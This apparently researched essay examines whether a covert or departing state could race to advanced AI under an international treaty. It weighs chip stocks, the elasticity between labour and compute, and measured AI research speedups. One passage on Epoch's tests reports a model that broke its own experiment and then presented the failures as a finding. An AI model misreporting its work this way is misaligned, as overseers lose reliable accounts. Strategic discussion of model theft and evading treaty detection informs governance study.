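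The group does not treat its covert-project estimates as settled. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, published *Plan A*, a list of research topics, the day after the scenario came out (Larsen, 2026). He wrote that many people on the team had different intuitions while they were working on the scenario and that they still had substantial uncertainty. He thought more work could improve the analysis significantly. The 10% is therefore a considered guess by people who disagreed with one another, and a government shouldn't rely on it being right to within a few percentage points.

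### When a state leaves openly

Only a covert breakout would be short of chips. A state that left the treaty openly could use all the chips it had, which would be 20 million H100e if it held a tenth of the world's 200 million, China's share in *AI 2027*. That is 40 times as many as the covert project has in the scenario, and more than the 15 million that a leading developer would have had before the deal, judging by that project's size. The state would have enough chips on the first day if it could keep the data centres running without foreign help.

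Plan A makes this problem worse by letting the stock of chips grow. Larsen reports that the researcher Tom Davidson calls the extra chips "dry tinder". The deal's rules would keep developers from using them for research that leads to an intelligence explosion, but if the rules broke down, developers could quickly switch the chips to that research. A ten-year deal might therefore end in a faster race than the one it stopped.

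A departing state might not need to steal a model. Plan A lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, so the state would probably already have models close to the ceiling. Theft would matter more under an agreement that froze everyone at their current level while one country was well ahead. A country that was behind could steal the leader's model while still a member, then leave and run it on all its own chips, giving it the computing power that a covert thief lacks.

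The group gives about a 50% chance that the deal will dissolve or become much weaker by 2040, five times its estimate of the chance that a covert project reaches TED-AI unnoticed. Astral Codex Ten points to earlier agreements. Russia and the United States kept limits on their nuclear weapons for decades, but the last treaty, New START, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. Alexander says the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

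The group's answer to dry tinder is what AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction". The parties would arrange to be able to destroy each other's data centres if the deal collapsed, so a state that left would lose the chips it hoped to use. One participant in the discussion described this as putting all the data centres in Mongolia, under the threat of Chinese bombing.

This could work only if each side believed that the other would carry out the threat quickly. Bombing a data centre is an act of war, even if both sides have agreed to the arrangement, and a government might hesitate if the departing state claimed to want only a better deal. The departing state would keep its 20 million H100e for every month that the government hesitated.

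Destroying the declared chips would also make the hidden ones matter more. The covert project's 500,000 H100e are 0.25% of a stock of 200 million. If the parties destroyed 99% of the declared chips, about 2 million would survive. The covert project would then have a fifth of the remaining chips, and its rivals could no longer outpace it.

The same problem came up in the AI Futures Project's discussion when a participant proposed dismantling chips and chip factories as part of the deal, a stricter option that Scher and colleagues had not chosen. The group member who had imagined the project with 100,000 GPUs replied that such a project would give a country little advantage under Plan A, where everyone else has far more chips, but might give it a large advantage in a world that had stopped making them.

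The participant was less worried, because countries willing to blow up their own chip factories would probably bomb a covert project if they found it. The participant put the chance that spies would find it at over 70%. Even a project that built smarter AI would have to build robots and factories to make much use of it, and other countries would notice that construction. Under Plan A, by contrast, the AI might gain control of some of the huge data centres and robot industries that already existed. The participant didn't think it was obvious which plan would be safer.

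Another option is to keep existing chips but sharply limit new ones, and let research on methods continue. A participant thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, and Larsen considers it easier to enforce than limits on research. A departing state would then have fewer chips to seize. But better methods would keep reaching covert projects, and the rest of the world would have a smaller advantage in chips to help it stay ahead of them.

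## Whether AI researchers can make up for missing compute

A covert project running many copies of a stolen model could have more research labour than a leading developer had before the treaty, with only a thirtieth of that developer's chips. Whether the labour can make up for the missing chips depends on the elasticity of substitution, an economic measure of how well one input can replace another. If it is high, a team short of chips can still make progress through better ideas and smaller, cleverer experiments, but if it is near zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra chips.

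### Thirty times the labour, a thirtieth of the chips

Economists often combine two inputs with a constant-elasticity formula:

R = [aL^r + (1 − a)K^r]^(1/r)

R is research output, L is research labour and K is experiment compute. All three are simplest to measure relative to a reference lab, which then has 1 of each. The weight a, between 0 and 1, is labour's importance relative to compute. The exponent r determines the elasticity, s = 1/(1 − r). When s is below 1, labour and compute are complements, and a shortage of one limits output however much there is of the other. When s is above 1, they are substitutes, and a team with plenty of one needs little of the other. When s is exactly 1, r is 0 and the formula becomes R = L^a × K^(1 − a).

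Suppose a is 0.5, and a thief has 30 times the reference lab's labour and one-thirtieth of its compute. If s is 0.5, then r is −1. The labour term in the brackets is 0.5/30, or about 0.02, and the compute term is 0.5 × 30, or 15. Output is 1 divided by the sum of these terms, so the thief's output is about 0.07 times the lab's. Almost all of the sum comes from the compute term, so more labour would barely help. If s is 1, the two factors of 30 cancel out and the thief's output matches the lab's.

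| Elasticity s | Exponent r | Output with 30 times the lab's labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 0.34 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | No limit |
| 2 | 0.5 | 8 | No limit |

If the thief had no stolen model and only a thirtieth of the lab's labour, its output would be 0.03. The theft therefore doubles its output if the elasticity is 0.5 and multiplies it by 240 if the elasticity is 2. Small differences just below 1 also matter a lot. To match the lab, the thief would need 3.3 times the lab's labour at an elasticity of 2, 30 times at 1, and about 90 million times at 0.83. At 0.71 no amount would be enough. (The example ignores the chips needed to run the AI researchers, which would have to come out of the same small stock.)

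Amdahl's law gives a simpler bound. If a fifth of the work can't be sped up, the whole job can go at most five times faster. In the ten-day research cycle described earlier, experiments took six days, so speeding up everything else could make the cycle at most about 1.7 times faster.

It is hard to know how large the fixed share is. *AI's most important number has never been measured*, an essay that applies the law to office work, points out that the published estimates are based on how people spend their time now, which may be far from the minimum the work requires. The same goes for experiments. A team that waits six days out of ten today might wait only two if it had almost free labour to plan each test, and the limit on its speedup would rise to five times.

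The economists Jones and Tonetti studied the same problem for the whole economy and call the slow tasks "weak links". In their model, growth accelerates slowly even after machines take over most tasks, because output still depends on the tasks that people do. AI research might have fewer weak links than the economy, but experiments are an obvious candidate.

### What four developers' spending shows

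*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) makes a first estimate of the elasticity for leading AI developers, based on what they bought. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and a developer that can easily use compute in place of people should respond by buying much more compute per person. If the elasticity is 2, a 10% rise in pay relative to the price of compute should lead to about 21% more compute per employee. If it is zero, compute per employee shouldn't change.

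Their data has 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and covers DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. They took headcounts from the business database PitchBook, training compute from Epoch AI, and compute prices from the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using. Average pay came from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports for the rest. They estimated the elasticity as the slope of a fitted line relating the logarithm of research compute per employee to the logarithm of pay relative to compute prices, allowing for fixed differences between companies.

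The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes them strong substitutes. In the example with equal weights, the thief would have about ten times the reference lab's output.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, which assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. They replaced compute in the formula with the number of these near-frontier experiments a company could run. To calculate that number, they divided the company's research compute by its training compute and multiplied the result by a constant for how well it can extrapolate from smaller tests. The elasticity fell to −0.10. In theory the elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, the thief's output would be one-thirtieth of the lab's, and the stolen labour would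 add nothing.

The same data can support both answers because the developers shifted their spending from staff towards compute over the decade. A unit of compute was getting cheaper relative to staff, so the developers seem to have substituted compute for staff. But training runs were growing so fast that a near-frontier experiment was getting more expensive relative to staff. If researchers need those experiments, the developers kept spending more on them despite the rising price, which suggests they couldn't do without them.

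| Data and method | Elasticity with compute | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu call the results of these checks qualitatively similar. That is fair for the second column, but in the first, calculating compute prices differently moves the elasticity from well above 1 to slightly below it. With an elasticity of 0.89, the thief in the example would have half the lab's output instead of ten times as much.

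The weakest data is on research compute. Whitfill and Wu's only source was a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. They warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot.

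The ratio may be wrong even for 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That is nine to one instead of one to three, though the two sources may separate research from training differently. An error of the same size in every year wouldn't affect the elasticity, but a ratio that changed over time would.

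Whitfill and Wu also note that they had data on only four companies, that their headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff, and that they treat all labour as equally good. They don't know which of the two versions is correct. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Even if the second version is right, a thief with fewer chips than the lab could keep up with the lab's research by planning a smaller training run. In that version, the pace of research depends on research compute relative to the size of the training run. A thief with a thirtieth of the lab's chips that plans a run a thirtieth of the size could run as many near-frontier experiments as the lab. But it would have to reach the forbidden capability with a thirtieth of the training compute, so it would need much better methods than the lab does.

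### Davidson and Epoch AI on compute bottlenecks

The debate about compute bottlenecks was originally about leading developers rather than thieves. People disagreed about whether automated AI research could cause a "software intelligence explosion", meaning an intelligence explosion that needs no new chips.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gave two reasons to doubt that AI researchers could make up for missing compute. Better software may not much reduce the compute that experiments need. Hardware and software have also improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas. In a later post, Epoch cited an estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. If AI research is similar, Epoch argued, an explosion in software progress would stop before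 software became ten times as efficient.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson's reply for Forethought, converts each elasticity into a speed limit, which is how much faster research could go with unlimited labour and no extra compute. With equal weights on labour and compute, the limit is 2 times at an elasticity of 0.5, about 6 times at 0.71, 32 times at 0.83 and about 1,000 times at 0.91. Estimates from the rest of the economy imply limits of roughly 2 to 100 times.

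Davidson thinks a limit below 10 is implausible and one below 30 is somewhat implausible. With unlimited expert labour, a developer could design far better experiments, run smaller ones, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the process. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment. Davidson's best guess is therefore an elasticity between 0.83 and 1.

These limits apply to a developer that keeps all its chips. They would be 30 times lower for a thief with a thirtieth of those chips, so a limit of 32 would only just get the thief to the developer's original speed.

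Davidson also doubts that the economic estimates apply to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. In the example, the thief's ratio of labour to compute is 900 times the lab's, so the same objection applies to any forecast about it, hopeful or not. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best instead of the median.

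Davidson's strongest argument is that when methods become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes the same argument about training runs, which would also get faster. If a thief made its methods 30 times as efficient, it could run as many experiments at a given level of capability as a developer with 30 times the chips could run using the old methods.

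The best reply is that researchers need to test new methods at close to full scale, and full scale keeps growing. Davidson answers that researchers might be able to extrapolate from ever smaller tests. In any case, the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute. Progress hasn't slowed, as it should have if those experiments were the bottleneck.

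That answer is stronger if the progress came from new discoveries. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of the measured gain may instead have come from using a few methods at ever larger scale. If so, rapid past progress is weaker evidence of how fast research could go without more compute. The evidence for this is shaky, and the article accepts that automated researchers might get around the problem.

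History also counts against a very low elasticity. A commenter on the forum version of Davidson's essay, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, estimated that labour at the frontier of AI had grown by three or four orders of magnitude in 13 years. The ratio of labour to compute changed enormously, and with a low elasticity the scarcer input should have become a hard limit, but neither input did. Davidson replied that this was "pretty compelling" against the simple formula, but less so against the version with near-frontier experiments.

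Epoch AI's other argument doesn't need a low elasticity. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate that compute takes about two-thirds of leading developers' research spending. In a competitive market, that share should equal the weight on compute, which is 1 − a in the formula. With that weight and an elasticity of 1, extra labour adds much less to research than in an example with equal weights.

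Ho and Whitfill apply this compute share to the returns to research, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. An explosion needs returns above 1. Their central estimates were above 1 before they allowed for compute, but the compute share cuts them by a factor of three, to below 1 in every case. For a thief with 30 times the labour and a thirtieth of the compute, the same share cuts output from 1 to 0.32, or from 0.34 to 0.14 at an elasticity of 0.83.

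The figures 0.14 and 0.32 may be the most useful for thinking about theft. They combine Davidson's range for the elasticity with Epoch's weight on compute, and neither side would find them absurd. The thief's research would run at 14% to 32% of the lab's speed, which is four to ten times as fast as it would with a thirtieth of the lab's labour. So theft could greatly speed up a covert project's research but still leave it much slower than a leading developer's.

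Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that software could increase effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year despite the bottlenecks. A treaty could fail after a much smaller gain, since the project with 10,000 chips needed only a tenfold increase.

### Runaway progress on a fixed stock of chips

If a thief can't get more chips, its AI can still do more research by becoming able to do more kinds of work or by using less computing for the same work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as a set of tasks, all of which a project needs. People can do any task, but AI can do only some. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work each chip does on them.

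Progress eventually stalls if AI only gets more efficient or only takes on new tasks. If it gets more efficient but can't take on new tasks, the project ends up waiting for people to do the rest. If it takes on new tasks but gets no more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work with no increase in the total supply of AI labour.

The model has an elasticity for each. When the underlying AI technology improves by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. Progress runs away, on fixed chips and with a fixed human staff, if both of these hold:

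- λη > β
- λμ > (1 − σ)β

Here β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find, λ (at most 1) accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61.

Nobody can observe η or μ directly, so Tadepalli converts each condition into a ratio of growth rates that must exceed 1. For efficiency, the ratio is growth in AI efficiency divided by growth in research staff. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold. In logarithms, that is 0.92 divided by 0.86, or 1.07.

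Tadepalli measures capability by the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would take. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software. Each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The resulting ratio is 3.45, well above 1.

Both central estimates meet their conditions, but the one for efficiency only narrowly does. When Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs from the plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the data is too poor to estimate one. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the draws, which is a more robust result. A treaty that modestly slowed efficiency gains might therefore prevent runaway progress among legal developers,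 though a covert project would presumably ignore the rule.

Neither condition depends on the number of chips, so in this model having few chips slows runaway progress but doesn't prevent it. Once AI does most of the research and efficiency is the constraint, a project with a thirtieth of the chips takes 30 times as long if λ is 1, the same as under tlevin's assumption.

The delay is shorter if large research teams waste effort. The forum comment *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity* discounts parallel work with an exponent, λ, of 0.7. At that value, the thief would need about 11 years to do what a leading developer does in one. That is close to the AI Futures Project's estimate of somewhat more than a decade for a covert project, though the agreement may be a coincidence.

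The model also suggests that a project without much AI help would struggle to make even a tenfold gain. At Tadepalli's central estimate, a tenfold gain takes 8.6 times as much cumulative research as the field has done so far. If λ is 1, the field would need about nine years to do that much research without adding researchers. At the past rate of progress, the gain would take 2.5 years, but only if the research staff more than doubled every year. A covert project couldn't hire that fast, but a stolen model might supply the added research labor instead.

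But in Tadepalli's model, "compute" means only the computing that runs AI researchers. The paper states that the model leaves out compute for experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of experiments would stop a thief. The model is best read as describing what a thief could do if it lacked only AI labour. It also assumes that people always have to do some of the work, so it doesn't apply to a stolen AI that could do all of it.

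Cunningham and colleagues account for experiments in their model and estimate that AI progress falls somewhat short of sustaining itself. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. For progress to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to make research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate is about 9%, based on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, and they think the figure has been rising.

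Two of them also summarised the paper in *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks, and couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How to measure the elasticity

More data of the same kind probably won't settle whether AI researchers can make up for missing compute, because labour and compute have grown together. *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity* estimates that methods improved three- to fourfold a year while effective labour grew 1.6-fold and hardware fourfold. Those totals don't show how much of the improvement came from labour and how much from hardware.

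An experiment could separate them. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. Cunningham and colleagues would also randomise labour, to show whether teams with more people lose less when their compute is cut. They note that this would be expensive and suggest using AI labour instead of people to save money. A cheaper option is for a developer to ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

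The survey would probably be too imprecise. With equal weights on labour and compute, doubling the researchers raises output by 33% if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 46% if it is 2, and a manager's guess isn't accurate enough to tell those apart. The gap is much wider with 100 times the labour, when output doubles at an elasticity of 0.5, rises tenfold at 1 and rises thirtyfold at 2. Nobody could hire 100 times as many people for a test, but a developer could run 100 times as many AI researchers on a small project while holding its experiment compute fixed.

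Some of the teams should have very little compute to make the result relevant to theft, since a thief would have far more labour per chip than any developer has today. The developer should also test the winning methods in a larger training run. Otherwise, a team might appear to have replaced compute with labour when it had only found improvements that don't work at scale.

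## How much today's models speed up AI research

Nobody has yet published an experiment on a team with plenty of AI labour but few chips, as a thief would have. The evidence on current models comes from trials of programmers, AI companies' figures on their own staff, and tests in which models do research tasks on their own. The most relevant figure for a treaty is METR's estimate, from November 2026, that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. Estimates of the labour speedup range from slightly below 1x (a slowdown) to about 12x, partly because they cover different kinds of work and models released more than a year apart.

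### Trials of programmers

METR ran a randomised trial from February to June 2025 with experienced open-source developers, who listed tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR randomly allowed or barred the use of AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), though the developers thought it was making them faster (METR, 2026). METR (2025) also had an AI agent attempt a few of the tasks alone. Its code often passed the automated tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

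Those models are long out of date. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (about 1.2 times as fast), and the 47 new ones took 4% less (about 1.04 times as fast). Both confidence intervals include zero effect.

METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than measured, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had left out tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 20 hours alone and two hours with AI. Leaving out such tasks can hide most of the benefit. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that take eight hours each with or without AI, and two that AI cuts from 20 hours each to two. AI would reduce the total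 from 120 hours to 84, a speedup of 1.4, but a trial without the last two tasks would show no speedup.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis, looked for larger gains in the same data. It estimated a 6% speedup overall, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a lot, and 25% for the developer who gained most, all well short of a doubling. But the analysis can't include tasks that developers never submitted.

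The trials are weak evidence about the effects of a theft today, because the models tested are at least a year old and the participants were maintaining software, which is only part of AI research. In 2025, developers were wrong about whether the models sped them up or slowed them down, and this may be the trials' most useful result. Several of the larger figures from AI companies are based on the same kind of judgement.

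### Speedups inside AI companies

Most published figures from AI companies measure labour or how much staff use AI. Only the last row of this table measures progress.

| Company | Measure | Reported figure | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff surveys on coding speed with AI | From 1.25 to 4 times in seven months | Labour |
| Anthropic | Informal staff estimates, autumn 2026 | About 12 times | Labour |
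| OpenAI | Days when a contributor's work would have taken over 24 hours without AI | From 2% to 8% in a year | Labour, upper bound |
| OpenAI | Daily spending on coding agents by the heaviest-using 10% of researchers | From about $1,000 to over $7,000 in one summer | Use |
| Anthropic | Share of AI research work that Claude leads | From under 1% to over 26% in six months | Use |
| Anthropic | Pace of improvement compared with the past | 1.5 to 1.9 times | Progress |

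The AI Futures Project cites the coding surveys, the latest of them from April 2026. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The company used the survey in its February 2026 risk report to argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with that conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, but based on other evidence, including its own tests.

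For the 24-hour measure, Epoch AI had language models estimate how long the work of 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex code would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, rather than relying on what staff think of their own speed. Epoch treats the result as an upper bound on the time saved, since people who had to write everything by hand would build less or build it differently. The extra code may also be worth little. METR's Kwa argues that if the rest of the job is a strict bottleneck, there is a limit to how much faster coding can raise code output. In a reader's example, where coding originally took half the time, output could at most double. A bigger rise would mean that the bottleneck isn't strict or that some of the code is wasted.

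The figures on spending and Claude-led work come from company posts. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites these posts as evidence that AI is already speeding up research a lot. The figures show that researchers are delegating much more to AI, but not how much longer the work would have taken without it. A team can spend seven times as much on agents without getting seven times as much done.

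Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic's system cards, which it publishes with new models, put the speedup in AI progress at a factor of 1.5 or more in one case and about 1.7 in another. To check this, METR staff then spent 11 weeks inside the company between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining data on unreleased models. They estimated a speedup of 1.9 by comparing growth in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8.

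AI's contribution to this acceleration is less certain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace rose by 90% and AI accounts for 80% of that increase, AI alone gives a progress speedup of about 1.7. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation, but thought that other factors had played a larger part in late 2025.

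The estimate also depends on which models the analyst includes. It falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models, and other choices give values from 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump with Mythos, and that the continuing acceleration appears only when the unreleased models are included. The benchmarks consist largely of tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check the rest of the case, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic redacted to avoid helping competitors.

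Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that applies when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much. In a filing for its stock market listing, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low.

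### How much faster the labour must be

A progress speedup of 2 implies a much larger labour speedup, which Cotra (2026) estimated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

Part of the progress comes from larger training runs, which AI researchers don't speed up, so methods have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and that the elasticity of substitution is 1, so with fixed compute, research output grows with the square root of labour. Improving methods two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times the labour. The labour needed also rises over time, since faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra's rough guess for today is 10 times the labour.

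That is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff report, but the agreement is weaker than it looks because the estimate depends on the weight given to compute and the assumed speedup in progress. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, as Ho and Whitfill estimated from research spending, the labour speedup is the cube of the speedup in methods, so speeding up methods 2 to 3 times takes a labour speedup of 8 to 27. If the true progress speedup is 1.4, Cotra's steps give an initial labour speedup of only about 3. According to the AI Futures Project, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated a labour speedup of 1.7 earlier in 2026. On Cotra's assumptions, methods would then improve only 1.3 times as fast.

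If METR is right about the speedup and its cause, labour seems able to replace compute more easily than the lowest estimates of the elasticity imply, at least for a developer with Anthropic's chips. An elasticity of 0.5 would limit the speedup from extra labour alone to twofold. A company whose methods were improving two to three times as fast would already be at or beyond that limit, unless it had also put much more compute into experiments.

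### From a coding speedup to a forecast

The AI Futures Project's second-quarter update for 2026 uses reported coding speedups to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive. In its simplest model, the extra speed (the speedup minus 1) doubles at regular intervals. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speedup of 2, a doubling time of five months and a speedup of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months.

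The answer is sensitive to the starting point, as other values from the update show:

| Coding speedup now | Doubling time | Time until speedup reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 5 months | 44 months |
| 2 | 5 months | 21 months |
| 4 | 5 months | 13 months |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 9 months |

The 1.04 figure is METR's result for new developers in late 2025, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound. The figure of 4 comes from Anthropic's April survey. The doubling time of three and a half months also comes from Anthropic's surveys, corrected for Mythos being unusually good.

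Kokotajlo suspects that the staff exaggerate but argues that a steady bias wouldn't affect the growth rate. That holds if they exaggerate the extra speed by the same factor each time. If the true figures were a third of those reported, the extra speed would have risen from 0.08 to 1 instead of from 0.25 to 3, which is still a twelvefold rise. But if enthusiasm for AI grew along with its abilities and led the staff to exaggerate more, the real doubling time would be longer.

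The project's full model also uses the length of tasks AI can complete and AI companies' revenue, and allows for the time it takes to train a new AI model with better methods. Kokotajlo was struck that all three approaches gave about the same date. The forecasters also compared real events with *AI 2027* and found them moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. One forecaster put the chance that it arrives by January 2030 at 60%, down from the model's 70%, to allow for obstacles the model leaves out.

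These forecasts assume that the leading company develops AI as fast as is technically possible. For a treaty, they are most useful for estimating when there will be an Automated Coder to steal. They don't apply to what a thief with few chips could do with one.

### Models doing research by themselves

If a model needs an expert to check everything it does, anyone who steals it needs an expert too. Epoch AI tested how far current models are from working alone by giving them tasks from its staff's work, such as analysing data, designing graphics and planning research projects. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used a checklist of what Epoch expects from an employee, and a model had to score 100% on a task before Epoch would hand it over. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye,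 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

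A model that scores 82% can save less than 82% of the work, because someone still has to find and fix its mistakes, and the remaining items may be the hardest. In October, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit for other models' answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the failures as an important finding about those models. In November, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

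Mistakes like these would especially hurt a project with few chips. A botched experiment may use up a week of a thief's computing time, while a large developer can repeat it the next day. A false finding could also send the next experiments in the wrong direction.

But Epoch mostly studies AI rather than training it, and 11 tasks are a small sample. Other evidence is more favourable to the models. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, meaning judging which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing, on tasks with answers that the testers could verify. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes from METR's tests of public models that the abilities needed for AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

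Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A thief could likewise come to need experts for fewer tasks.

### Why the experts disagree

Better measurements might not end the argument. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, brought together researchers from AI companies, government, universities and civil society to discuss automated AI research. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that levels off while people are still better at some important things.

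The two groups had different pictures of how automation works. In one, AI takes over more and more of the research, and each improvement speeds up the next. In another, AI takes over just as much of the work, but the gains become too small to sustain the acceleration. Progress could also be limited by work that AI can't do, as in Amdahl's law. Or research could keep producing new kinds of work that only people can do, so progress would be fast but still depend on them.

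METR's estimate for Anthropic is consistent with all four. A doubling could be the start of an explosion, or most of the gain a company gets before it reaches a bottleneck. Toner and colleagues note that each side can explain away evidence against its view. If models are bad at using a mouse and keyboard, one side can blame limited intelligence and the other can blame poor software that someone will soon fix. When AI automates another set of tasks, sceptics can reply that those tasks were unusually easy to define and check.

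Toner and colleagues suggest watching how developers divide compute for experiments between ideas from people and ideas from AI. This split might be more informative than a survey, because developers would be committing scarce chips based on the AI's judgement. They also suggest checking whether researchers continually have to take on new kinds of work as AI automates the old ones.

Mathematics has since become the main example for those who expect fast progress. In 2024 models could barely solve high-school competition problems, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel, a podcaster who had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months.

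AI proves theorems, but people often object that it hasn't shown it can ask deep questions or open up new fields. Patel thinks this matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand, whereas AI companies want a method that works, even if nobody knows why. Many advances in AI have come from persistence and from combining known ideas, which models are good at. One AI researcher told Patel that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

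Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. Epoch's results fit this view, since models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel concedes that models' weak ability to learn on the job makes them less productive.

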